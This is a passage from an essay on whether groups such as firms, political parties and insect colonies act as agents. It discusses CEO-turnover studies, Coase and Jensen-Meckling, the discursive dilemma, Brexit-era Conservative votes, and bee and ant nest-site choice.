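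Problems with the test could account for much of the disagreement. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, mostly got weaker results when they tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers "explained" company policies about as well as the real ones. This can happen when a company's debt changes slowly. If one expensive factory keeps debt high for five years, any manager assigned to those years will seem to explain it.

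These results favour the firm over the person, but a study of illness supports the opposite conclusion. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared firms' results with the time their chief executives spent in hospital. Using data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, it found significant effects on profitability and investment. Each firm keeps the same chief executive in this design, so the board's choice of a new one can't explain these effects. A 2011 draft, *Estimating the Value of The Boss*, reports that firms did worse while their chief executives were ill. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

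The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A chief executive who dies gets a successor, but one who is in hospital for two weeks leaves her role empty, much as a robot with a broken gripper rights fewer bottles until someone fits a new one. The firms also differ. INSEAD (2020) describes the Danish ones as small and medium-sized, and Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in family-controlled firms, growing firms and industries that rely heavily on skilled people. A small family firm may depend on its head as the sailing club depends on the member with the only trailer.

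Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, explain some of the variation with a model in which managers in complex environments concentrate on what they know best, so small differences in expertise can lead firms to behave very differently. In simpler environments, attention evens out the differences. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that many deaths of chief executives cause large changes in share prices, some up and some down. These changes reflect investors' expectations of a successor, which may be wrong.

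This evidence suggests that a firm's financial policies mostly stay the same when its chief executive leaves unexpectedly, though its profits can suffer if nobody takes over. Large policy changes tend to accompany deliberate changes of leader. If a board dismisses a cautious chief executive because it wants to buy up competitors, the firm has chosen the new policy, even though it begins under a new leader. In a firm whose chief executive picks the board, it would be more accurate to say that she chose the policy.

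None of these studies directly tests whether a firm keeps its goal. They mainly measure the methods a firm uses, such as borrowing and acquisitions, and a new leader may borrow more to pursue the same profits. They also don't show what would happen if the same managers stayed but privately came to want something else, which is the change economists have worried about most.

### Is a firm a small market?

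In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. A ferry company could hire a captain by auction for every crossing, but it would have to find out what captains charge, negotiate with them and write a new contract each time. It saves these costs by hiring a captain for a year under one contract that leaves the details open. She then moves to another route because a manager tells her to, not because the price of captains has risen there. Coase predicted that a firm will grow until arranging one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing from outside.

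Coase's firm differs from a market because people in it follow directions. Hayek similarly distinguished an enterprise, which has a single scale of ends, from the market order around it. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972 that an employer's authority is an illusion. They compared an employer telling a clerk to type a letter to a customer telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell her. In their view, either party can end the relationship, and an employer can do nothing worse than that.

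In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. They argued that a firm's behaviour, like a market's, results from a balance between people with conflicting aims, and that it is a mistake to ask what the firm itself wants. They thought people often make this mistake about organisations but rarely about the wheat market.

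Their main example is an owner who sells part of her firm and goes on managing it. Suppose she could charge the firm $10,000 for a luxury that is worth $4,000 to her. As the sole owner she would refuse, because she would pay the full $10,000. If she owns only 25 per cent, the luxury costs her $2,500, so she buys it, and the other owners lose $7,500. Investors who expect this will pay $7,500 less for their shares. She then bears the whole cost and ends up $6,000 worse off, so she would gain by accepting an audit that prevents the purchase and costs her less than $6,000.

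In this example the firm's conduct follows private aims very closely. A change in who owns the shares turns a careful firm into a wasteful one, even though the manager and the business stay the same. The audit that makes the firm careful again also exists because it benefits an individual. The firm looks rather like the economy of Ann and Ben, where redistribution changed what the market maximised.

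The robustness tests show differences between a firm and a market. The captain's contract is with the company, and it stays in force even if every director, shareholder and colleague is replaced. Jensen and Meckling can accept that as a convenience of the legal fiction. Changed circumstances are harder for them to explain. If the harbour silts up, no contract specifies what each employee should do. Independent captains would look for new customers or renegotiate with the old ones. The company can decide to move to another harbour, and a captain who disagrees will usually sail from there. To predict what she does, we need to know what the company has decided, whereas a grocer needs to know only what the customer in front of him wants.

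This answer is incomplete. The captain follows the decision because she wants her wages, and the directors make it for their own reasons. It seemed fair to explain the traffic that blocked an ambulance by what drivers wanted and how the roads were laid out. Jensen and Meckling could likewise count contracts and voting rules as part of each employee's situation, and everything the company does would then follow from what individuals want, given those rules. But unlike a road layout, the rules make people act on a decision for the whole company. That justifies treating the company's decision as a cause, but someone could refuse to call it the company's intention without getting any facts wrong.

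Firms also vary in how well they fit Jensen and Meckling's description. A brokerage whose brokers keep their own clients and share only an office would fit it quite well, as would a taxi platform whose drivers choose when to work. Under the tests, such firms would be closer to markets than to the sailing club, whatever their legal form.

### Competition as the source of purpose

Another argument is that firms behave as if they had goals because of pressures outside them. In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn pointed out that economists predict firms better than they predict consumers. They attributed the difference to competition rather than to clearer thinking by firms. A firm in a fiercely competitive market must make as much profit as it can or go out of business, so an economist can work out its behaviour from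 its position in the market. A consumer who spends her money badly faces no such pressure and remains a consumer.

Suppose half of a city's 100 bakeries use oil ovens and the other half use gas. The price of oil doubles, and 40 of the oil bakeries close. The share of bakeries with gas ovens rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although no bakery has switched fuel. An economist who looked only at the averages might conclude that bakeries had responded sensibly to the price. Alchian made a similar point in 1950. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who met the travellers who got through might credit them with foresight.

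The test of situational robustness can separate these cases if we apply it to one firm at a time. A bakery has adjusted if it replaces its oven, but not if it closes. Cantor Fitzgerald changed its business within days, much faster than competition could have replaced it with a better-suited firm. Even a firm that competition has shaped may still have the goal. Pettit allows that an agent may pursue its purposes because something selected it to do so.

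Competition also eliminates inefficient firms less thoroughly than the argument requires. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Inefficient firms can evidently survive for a long time, so a firm's position in the market doesn't determine everything it does. This supports the view that firms' own procedures matter, though it hardly shows that the procedures are rational.

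Satz and Ferejohn still have a point about what firms want. If a company stops caring about costs as soon as it gains a monopoly, its earlier thrift is evidence about its competitors as much as about itself. It may always have had a procedure for making plans but no settled commitment to profit. Observers can learn more from conduct that competition doesn't reward. Cantor's payments to the families are not a clear example. A rival without such obligations could have kept the money, but a broker's clients need to trust its word, and Cantor would probably have lost some of them if it had broken that promise.

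## Political parties

Like a firm, a political party has offices that outlast the people who fill them and spokespersons who can make commitments on its behalf. But voters have to judge an opposition party mainly by its statements, whereas customers judge a ferry company mainly by its boats. Many people also join a party because they have strong views about what it should say, and they can contradict its leader on television within hours. A party's statements are therefore harder to keep consistent than a firm's.

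### Three votes and one budget

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a party that settles its policies one at a time by majority vote. In March it announces that it won't increase taxes, and in June that it will increase defence spending. In September it has to decide about spending on everything else. Suppose it has three members, or three equally large factions, who vote like this:

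| | Taxes | Defence budget | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hold | Raise | Cut |
| B | Hold | Cut | Raise |
| C | Raise | Raise | Raise |
| Majority | Hold | Raise | Raise |

Each member has a workable budget. If each spending increase costs £5 billion and each cut saves £5 billion, A and B each pay for one increase with one cut, while C pays for two increases with £10 billion in new taxes. The majority's budget spends £10 billion more without raising taxes. Borrowing could fill the gap, so the example works only if the party has ruled that out.

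Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a "doctrinal paradox" that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts, where most judges can accept each condition for liability even though most also think the defendant isn't liable. The party must either follow the majority of its members on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent by overruling a majority on some issue.

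Pettit thinks a party must usually stay consistent, because otherwise voters would treat it as a "laughing-stock" and no course of action could keep all its promises. He expects it to let earlier decisions settle later ones. After the votes in March and June, the party has to cut other spending, although two of its three members want to increase it. It could occasionally withdraw an old pledge instead, but nobody would rely on a party that did so whenever a new vote conflicted with one.

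If the first two decisions always bind the party, their order determines its whole budget:

| Issues the party decides first | What it must then do | Whose budget this is |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and defence | Reduce other spending | A's |
| Taxes and other spending | Reduce defence spending | B's |
| Defence and other spending | Increase taxes | C's |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore obtain any of the three budgets without changing anyone's mind, so the party's view may depend as much on its chair as on its members. The party may still have a view, because people are also bound by promises they would not have made if they had considered the questions in a different order.

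### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit ask for a procedure with robust group rationality. The procedure must satisfy universal domain, which means it accepts every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are consistent and complete. The group's resulting judgments must also be consistent and complete. They are complete if, for each proposition on its agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation. Majority voting on each issue fails this requirement when members hold judgments like those of A, B and C.

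List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, had already proved that many other procedures fail too. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people whose agenda includes two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. The group's judgments must be complete, consistent and deductively closed, so that it also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. No procedure can guarantee this while satisfying three conditions:

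- Universal domain, as above.
- Anonymity, which means that it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity, which means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Given anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many members support it, so the group has to treat any two propositions with equally many supporters alike. Suppose one of three members accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has to accept "not P" along with "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

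The same argument works for any larger odd number of members, since we can keep adding pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other accepts neither. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept P and half "not P". The group then has to accept both P and "not P", or neither.

So a party has to give something up. It can drop anonymity and let its leader decide, or drop completeness and leave awkward questions out of its manifesto. It can also drop systematicity, as Pettit's party does when it treats taxes and defence as settled and derives the rest. To work out that party's view on other spending, we need to know how its members voted on taxes and defence as well as their views on other spending.

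### Straw votes

Pettit favours a procedure that doesn't fix in advance which issues take priority. Members take a provisional, or straw, vote on each new issue, and the chair compares the result with the party's record. If the two conflict, the members discuss which judgment to give up and vote again. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) describes this as feedback that gives members an overview of what they have jointly said.

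In September, the straw vote is two to one for more spending. The chair points out that the party has no money for it. Each member prefers her own budget as the solution, so the next vote could end in a three-way tie. But suppose B thinks that breaking a published pledge would hurt the party more than the extra spending would help the country. She sides with A, and the party decides to cut other spending.

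The party is now committed to a policy that most of its members reject. B still thinks, as C does, that the country should spend more, but she voted to spend less because of what the party had already announced. The sailing club's secretary only carried out a decision she disliked, whereas B helped to make one. B's vote expresses a group-dependent attitude, and someone who knew only what she wanted for the country would have predicted her vote incorrectly.

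A party that divides up its work can adopt a view that every member rejects. Moen takes an example from Franz Dietrich and List, which fits a party that leaves money to its treasury team and ships to its defence team. Suppose the treasury team thinks the country can afford new warships but that they wouldn't be worth buying. The defence team thinks the country should buy them if it can afford them, but that it can't afford them. Nobody in the party would buy the ships. But if the party accepts each team's judgment on that team's own subject, it holds that the country can afford the ships and should buy them if it can, so it has to promise to buy them.

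### How much disagreement to prepare for

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that robust group rationality was too strong a requirement. In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), he described List and Pettit's approach as constructivist and contrasted it with an ecological one. Roughly, a constructivist designs a procedure to meet a standard of reason set in advance, while an ecological theorist asks how well an existing practice works in the conditions people actually face. A party's members may never hold the combination of opinions that would make its voting rule fail, in which case it's hard to see why the party should need protection against that combination.

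List and Pettit replied in 2012 that the robustness a group needs depends on how much disagreement it can expect. Building codes are similarly stricter where earthquakes are likely. This answer is sensible, but it makes robust group rationality a matter of degree rather than a fixed condition. It also leaves the party to estimate how much disagreement it will face, and that estimate may be wrong.

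List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that a group avoids the impossibility if its members' disagreements have a structure called unidimensional alignment. This means that we can line the members up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Since that person's judgments are consistent, so are the majority's.

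A, B and C can't form such a line because each disagrees with both of the others about something: A about other spending, B about defence and C about taxes. Each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If someone who opposed all three increases replaced A, the order would be the newcomer, B, C, and majority voting would produce B's budget.

A party whose factions differ only in how far left or right they are can manage with simple votes, but it needs more elaborate procedures when a new issue divides people who used to agree.

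### Members who vote against what they believe

Procedures that derive a party's policy from its reasons give members a motive to misstate those reasons. Moen imagines a party that votes on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming and whether, if they do, it should support policies to reduce them. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but two of them don't want the party to support the policies. To prevent that, they also vote against the scientific claim. The party then officially denies that emissions cause warming, although all its members believe they do.

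The two members don't need the false votes in this example, because they can already outvote the third on whether the party should act. Moen says the false votes protect them in case a colleague changes sides. In other cases, a false vote changes the policy. Suppose a party will promise a carbon tax only if it judges that the tax would cut emissions and that households could afford it.

| | Would it cut emissions? | Could households afford it? | Promise the tax? |
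|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, voting honestly | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Party, if B votes honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, voting strategically | No | No | No |
| Party, if B votes strategically | No | Yes | No |

If everyone votes honestly on the two reasons, the party promises a tax that both B and C oppose. B can prevent this by voting that the tax wouldn't cut emissions. The party then adopts that view, although two of its three members believe the opposite.

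Moen concludes that it doesn't help to treat the party as an agent with beliefs of its own. An observer who expected it to believe what its well-informed members believe would predict the wrong answer, whereas B's wish to stop the tax explains the answer the party actually gives. He notes that List and Pettit know about strategic voting and show that honest voting is safe if the group treats each proposition independently and extra votes for a proposition can never defeat it. But a party's issues are usually connected. List and Pettit's other solution is to persuade members to care more about the party's reasons than about its decisions, which they admit is difficult.

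The objection is a good reason not to trust a party's official judgment as evidence about carbon taxes, but a less convincing reason to deny that the party has a view. After the vote, candidates will have to say that the tax wouldn't cut emissions, and A may have to say so on television despite believing that it would. B's strategy explains how the party came to this view, but we need the view itself, and A's readiness to follow it, to explain what A says.

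Moen also considers a person, Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He says she differs from the party because there are no smaller agents inside her who vote strategically. That is true, but it isn't obvious why this matters, since her false belief guides her actions much as the party's guides its own.

### Teams and coalitions

Political scientists also disagree about whether a party has aims of its own. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs defined a party as a team of people who want to win elections and hold office. He used "team" to mean people who agree on all their goals, so he could treat each party almost as one person. In his theory, parties choose policies to win elections, so a party should move to the left if voters do. Downs knew that real parties were less united, but he assumed full agreement to simplify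 his theory. Because of this assumption, the theory doesn't explain how a party keeps its views consistent.

In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Kathleen Bawn and colleagues (2012) describe American parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists with intense demands about particular policies. These groups agree on candidates who will serve all of them. Suppose sugar growers want a tariff, gun owners want fewer licences and churches want shops to close on Sundays. Each group cares little about the others' demands and accepts them to get its own met. The candidate promises all three policies, even if most people in the coalition privately dislike or don't care about each policy.

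The two theories predict different results when the people involved change. In Downs's party, a new leader who also wants to win will adopt the same policies as the old one, but the policies will change if the voters do. In Bawn and colleagues' party, a new candidate also makes little difference, but the tariff will disappear if the sugar growers leave. Such a coalition resembles Jensen and Meckling's picture of the firm, since its platform is a bargain among people with separate aims. It would be more than a bargain if it could answer questions the bargain didn't cover, and if the groups that disliked the answer still campaigned for it.

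Bawn and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that inconsistency would ruin a party. Most voters pay little attention to politics, which creates an "electoral blind spot" where parties can serve their own groups. A party could presumably hide a contradiction there too. This weakens Pettit's claim about ridicule, but his other reason still holds, since a party that takes office can't pass a budget whose parts don't add up.

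Members of a party may vote together only because they already agree, as Keith Krehbiel pointed out in *Where's the Party?* (1993). If most Republicans in Congress want lower taxes, they will vote for them whether or not the party asks. James Snyder and Tim Groseclose (2000) tried to separate party pressure from shared views. They estimated legislators' own views from lopsided votes, on which leaders have little reason to press anyone, and compared these estimates with how legislators voted when the vote was close. On many close votes, legislators supported their party more than the estimates predicted. This was common on budgets, taxes and procedure, but less so on moral questions such as abortion. So the same party can resemble the sailing club on some subjects and a crowd of like-minded people on others.

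### Do new people bring new positions?

Researchers usually measure a party's position by coding the sentences of its manifestos or by asking experts to place it on a left-right scale. In *Why Do Parties Change Position?* (2013), Gijs Schumacher, Catherine de Vries and Barbara Vis studied the manifestos of 55 parties in ten European democracies between 1977 and 2003. They found that parties dominated by their leaders tended to move with the average voter, whereas those dominated by activists tended to move with their own supporters. Parties can therefore respond differently to the same change in public opinion, depending on who makes their decisions.

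Later studies found less movement. Russell Dalton and Ian McAllister's *Random Walk or Planned Excursion?* (2015) found that experts' placements of parties were very stable over time. Tom O'Grady and Tarik Abou-Chadi's *Not So Responsive After All* (2019) measured European public opinion separately on several kinds of issue and found almost no sign that parties responded to it. The disagreement may partly come from the manifestos, because a party can write more about a subject without changing its position on it. A party's position may be stable because the party trains newcomers to accept its line, or because only people who already agree with it join.

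A British example separates these explanations because the leader openly disagreed with his party. Jeremy Corbyn, who became Labour leader in 2015, had opposed nuclear weapons for decades. In July 2016 he voted in Parliament against renewing Britain's Trident nuclear submarines, but most Labour MPs voted for it, in line with the policy of the party's conference. In 2017 Labour fought an election under Corbyn on a manifesto that supported renewal. Large trade unions in the party wanted to protect shipyard jobs, which fits Bawn and colleagues' account, but the policy also survived a leader who would have abandoned it.

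In the US Congress, the parties' positions depend largely on who holds the seats. Sean Theriault (2006) attributed about two-thirds of the growing distance between the parties to new members replacing old ones, and the rest to members who changed how they voted.

It can also be hard to tell whether a party follows its supporters or they follow it. Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could tell some Republicans that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many respondents moved toward the position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. Their attitudes were thus partly group-dependent, and an observer who used them to explain the party's position would be mistaking an effect for a cause.

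### The Conservatives and Brexit

The British Conservative Party lost its unity in early 2019 and regained it by the end of the year. Britain had voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. Theresa May, who became prime minister soon afterwards, had campaigned to stay but promised to carry out the result. In November 2018 her government agreed terms of departure with the EU, but Parliament had to approve them and refused three times.

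| Vote in 2019 | For the deal | Against the deal | Conservative MPs against | Result if those MPs had voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 202 | 432 | 118 | 320 to 314 |
| 12 March | 242 | 391 | 75 | 317 to 316 |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 | 34 | 320 to 310 |

In the last column, everyone else's vote is unchanged. On that assumption, the Conservatives could have passed the deal every time by all voting for it, though once the margin would have been a single vote.

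By March the party's leading members were contradicting one another in public. On 13 March its whips, the MPs who tell colleagues how to vote, instructed Conservatives to oppose a motion that ruled out leaving without a deal. Four cabinet ministers abstained and kept their jobs. The next day the Brexit secretary, Stephen Barclay, recommended the government's own motion to delay Brexit and then voted against it. He broke no instruction, because the party had given its MPs a free vote. But if a ferry company's managers had behaved this way, a school would have kept its own boat rather than rely on the company's promise.

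Conservative MPs had backed the deal by 196 to 118 in January, so the party had a clear majority view and a leader authorised to state it. Its problem was that many in the minority wouldn't vote for a decision they opposed, which is not a discursive dilemma. The House of Commons as a whole was closer to one. That spring it voted against the deal, against leaving without a deal, and against cancelling Brexit if no deal could be reached, although one of these had to happen eventually.

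The party still voted together on some questions. On 16 January, the day after 118 Conservatives helped to defeat the deal, all 118 voted against the opposition's attempt to bring down the government, which survived by 325 to 306. Someone who knew only the party's line would have predicted this vote correctly, but not the previous day's.

Some rebels had their own organisation, the European Research Group, which was chaired by Jacob Rees-Mogg and wanted a cleaner break with the EU. For a while it seemed better than the party at keeping its members together on Brexit, but it split too. On 29 March, Rees-Mogg voted for the deal, while 28 of the hardliners still voted against it.

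The party could remove its leader through a confidence vote, but its MPs had already held one in December 2018. May won it by 200 to 117, and the rules barred another for a year. She announced in May 2019 that she would resign. In July the party's members chose Boris Johnson, who had voted against the deal twice before supporting it in the final vote.

Johnson punished rebellion far more severely than May had. On 3 September, 21 Conservative MPs helped the opposition take control of Parliament's agenda so that it could pass a law against leaving without a deal. The government lost by 328 to 301. If the 21 had supported it, it would have won by 322 to 307. That evening Johnson expelled all 21, including two former chancellors of the exchequer, from the parliamentary party. May could hardly have expelled 118 MPs and gone on governing. Johnson didn't have a working majority either, but he wanted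 an election.

In October Johnson agreed a revised deal with the EU, and every Conservative MP who took part in its first main vote in Parliament supported it. The party readmitted ten of the 21 MPs a week later. Before the December election Johnson said that all Conservative candidates had promised to vote for his deal. The party won a majority of 80 seats, and none of the 11 MPs it hadn't readmitted kept a seat. When the deal returned to Parliament that month, no Conservative voted against it.

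The restored party line is weaker evidence of internal robustness than it looks, because the party chose replacement candidates who promised in advance to support its policy. Their own promises, and perhaps their own opinions, explain much of how they voted. On the other hand, the party's leader and officials removed the rebels and demanded the promises, much as a firm might replace managers who ignored its instructions. This control over membership distinguishes the party from a traffic jam, which doesn't select its drivers.

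Pettit doesn't say how divided a group can be before it stops being one agent. A more useful test than the level of disagreement or the number of rebels seems to be whether, on a particular subject, the party can settle on a position that enough of its members will act on even when they dislike it. By this standard, the Conservatives weren't a single agent on Brexit in March 2019, although they still were on staying in office. Disagreement alone can't settle the question, because acquiescence matters only when people disagree. A count of rebels can't either, since 34 were as decisive in March as 118 had been in January.

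A lasting split is different because an outsider can ask each side what it will do. When the Conservatives divided over grain tariffs in 1846, the followers of the prime minister, Robert Peel, became a separate group with its own leaders, and many later helped to form the Liberal Party. In March 2019, a European negotiator could not ask each side of the Conservative Party what it would do, and would have learned more by counting Conservative MPs than by asking the prime minister.

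## Insect colonies and whole societies

A honeybee swarm is a good test of whether a group can be an agent without a spokesperson. Thousands of bees regularly settle on one new home and fly there together, although the queen gives no orders and no bee collects the others' opinions. Firms and parties, by contrast, have people who can announce a decision, even if too few members act on it, as happened in the Conservative Party in March 2019.

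### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, a crowded honeybee colony splits. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who cluster on a branch while some of them look for a hollow tree. According to American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, several hundred bees in a swarm of up to 10,000 search, and they find a dozen or more possible cavities.

A scout that finds a good cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, a repeated short run whose angle and length indicate the cavity's direction and distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the cavity and may dance for it too. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) found in *Nest-site selection in honey bees* that scouts make more of these runs for better sites, so better sites gain supporters faster.

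Hardly any bees in a swarm can compare possible nest sites. Most never visit one, and most scouts visit only one, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. To find out how swarms still agree on a site, Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, labelled the bees and filmed their dances. The scouts advertised many sites at first but only one by the end, and it wasn't always the one they had advertised first. Some scouts switched sites, but most of those that had danced for a losing site just stopped dancing.

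Once enough scouts have gathered at a cavity, usually ten or more outside and probably more inside, they return and rouse the swarm to leave. Biologists call this number a quorum. When experimenters put five good boxes side by side, the scouts spread out among them and took longer to reach a quorum at any one box. The swarm left later, even though the dances all pointed to the same place.

In a forest, researchers can't easily know which cavities a swarm has considered. Seeley therefore took swarms to Appledore Island, a treeless island six miles off the coast of Maine, as he explains in Northern Woodlands' *honeybee house hunting*. In the 2001 study, each swarm could choose between one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, which bees accept but have less room for winter honey. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If swarms picked boxes at random, at least four out of five would choose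 the large one less than 1 per cent of the time. Five trials is a small sample, though, and the results don't show how well a swarm would choose in a forest full of hollow trees.

### Breaking a tie

A swarm could get stuck between two equally good cavities, and it can't split up because it has only one queen. Stop signals between scouts help it choose. A scout committed to one site may butt a bee dancing for another and buzz briefly, and a bee that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again.

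*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process with a model. For two equally good sites, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to each and xᵤ the uncommitted share. Then

dx₁/dt = γxᵤ − αx₁ + ρxᵤx₁ − βx₁x₂,

with a matching equation for x₂. Uncommitted scouts discover site 1 by themselves (γ), committed ones lose interest (α), dancers recruit uncommitted scouts (ρ), and supporters of site 2 stop supporters of site 1 (β). If we subtract one equation from the other, the discovery and stop-signal terms cancel:

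d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρxᵤ − α)(x₁ − x₂).

A small lead therefore grows if ρxᵤ is greater than α, meaning that dancers recruit scouts faster than scouts lose interest. In a steady tie, with a share x committed to each site, the original equation gives

ρxᵤ − α = βx − γxᵤ/x.

Without stop signals, β is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so any lead shrinks and the tie persists. If ρ exceeds α and stop signals are frequent enough, a lead grows. Stop signals return scouts from both sides to the uncommitted pool, where the side with more dancers recruits more of them, so the colony can break a tie without any bee having to notice it.

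### Consistent colonies of inconsistent ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies and also have to choose nests. They prefer dark cavities with small entrances. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how a scout slowly leads another ant to a site she has found, waiting longer before she does so if the site is poor. When the number of scouts leading others to one site reaches a threshold, they begin carrying nestmates there, which is faster than leading them.

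Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared whole colonies with isolated ants in *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011). They gave both the same difficult choice between a nest with a better entrance and a darker nest. They then added a decoy, a nest clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. A decoy shouldn't change a consistent chooser's preference between the original two, but human shoppers often move towards the option that clearly beats it. The decoy changed the isolated ants' preferences but not the colonies'.

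A colony may avoid the mistake because its ants don't need to compare nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* proposes that an ant visiting a nest either commits to it or keeps searching, and is more likely to commit to a better nest. Suppose she commits to the better of two nests on 80 per cent of her visits to it, and to the poorer on 20 per cent of her visits to that one. If she finds both equally often, she will end up at the better one 80 per cent of the time. Adding a third nest that no ant ever accepts would use up some visits but wouldn't change this four-to-one ratio.

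Combining many ants' choices then reduces the remaining errors. If 11 ants choose independently in this way, a majority will pick the better nest about 99 per cent of the time. Real ants recruit one another, so their choices aren't independent and an early mistake can spread. In a later experiment, Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues found that colonies did better than single ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was obvious.

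The opposite happened in the political party that voted on taxes and defence, where three members with consistent budgets produced an inconsistent one. So we can't infer whether a group is consistent from whether its members are.

### Does a colony pursue anything?

A beekeeper can test how a colony copes with new members by replacing its queen with an unrelated one. Summer workers live only about six weeks, so within a few months the new queen's daughters make up nearly the whole colony. They may be gentler or more aggressive than the old workers, and beekeepers often replace a queen for that reason, but the colony still stores honey, keeps its young warm and produces swarms.

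It's harder to change bees' private aims, because they have few. Reproduction is the closest thing to one. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. While there is a queen, other workers eat most of these eggs. If the colony loses its queen and can't raise another, this policing breaks down, many workers lay eggs, and the colony dies out. The colony can therefore survive only limited conflict of interest among its members.

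Colonies also adjust well to changed circumstances. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* describes how a forager that has fought at a food source gives stop signals to bees whose dances advertise that source. Each signal usually only makes a dancer pause, but many together reduce recruitment to the dangerous source.

The difficult question is whether the behavior of individual bees fully explains the behavior of the swarm. If we knew how each bee responds to a cavity, a dance, a stop signal and a gathering of other scouts, we could work out where the swarm will go. We can explain a traffic jam in much the same way, from how each driver responds to the car ahead.

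But a swarm differs in two ways. The number of scouts at each cavity varies with the cavity's quality and determines where the swarm flies, just as an internal state guided the kitchen robot's arm. The swarm also acts on the result as a whole, which a market never does. All the bees move to one place and survive or starve together, so natural selection has favoured bees whose habits make swarms choose well. This selection, which road traffic has not undergone, gives us a reason to say that choosing a good home is the swarm's goal, even though no bee has compared the homes on offer.

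Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, reach a similar conclusion using different requirements for agency. They hold that an agent sets itself apart from its surroundings, changes its relation to them mainly through its own activity, and acts to meet its own needs. Insect colonies recognise their members by chemical markers, and some insects die defending the colony. Stapleton and Froese think such colonies may be the clearest examples of agents made up of other agents.

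They doubt that a flock of birds is an agent. In a well-known simulation, a flock forms when each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and stays close to them. If the birds stop following these rules, the flock disappears, and it has no other way of adjusting to survive. Pettit is more open to counting flocks as agents, at least when they find food in many different environments.

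### Could people do the same?

Pettit accepts that ant and bee colonies pursue goals much as a single animal does. He calls them organic agents because their members contribute more or less mechanically, like the cells of a body. His argument about the traffic around an ambulance concerned people, so colonies aren't counterexamples to it. But they show that a group can be an agent without a common voice.

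Pettit then asks whether people could form an agent in this way. A flock might find food because each bird turns towards any food it detects and stays close to its neighbours. He assumes that similar automatic habits couldn't turn people into a group agent. When someone contributes to a group's purpose, we think we can in principle blame her for what she did, or that she can justify or excuse it. We don't regard it as a reflex. Human groups therefore have to rely on acquiescence.

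This reason doesn't seem strong enough to rule out a human group that works like a swarm. Suppose 300 families herd sheep in a valley. A family that finds good grass praises it to others, and the better the grass, the stronger the praise. Families that hear the praise go and look. Once 20 families have camped in one place, the rest follow. Each family can answer for what it said and where it moved, but nobody has thought about how the group chooses. Yet every spring the families end up on the best pasture, much as the swarms chose the 40-litre box.

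Pettit says we would hardly regard people as members of a group agent if they didn't foresee their contribution to it. That may be right, and it would be unfair to blame a family for the valley's choice if the family didn't know the valley was making one. But this concerns whom we would recognise as a member and hold responsible, so it doesn't show that the valley lacks a goal.

A better objection is that each family wants good grass anyway, so the families' own wishes explain the result. People are also less likely than bees to keep such a pattern going. A herder who works out how the families choose a pasture together can praise a poor one and keep the good one for her own sheep, whereas a scout bee would gain little by sending her own swarm to a bad tree. These objections give reason to expect swarm-like human groups to be rare or short-lived, but not impossible.

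### A society in a pandemic

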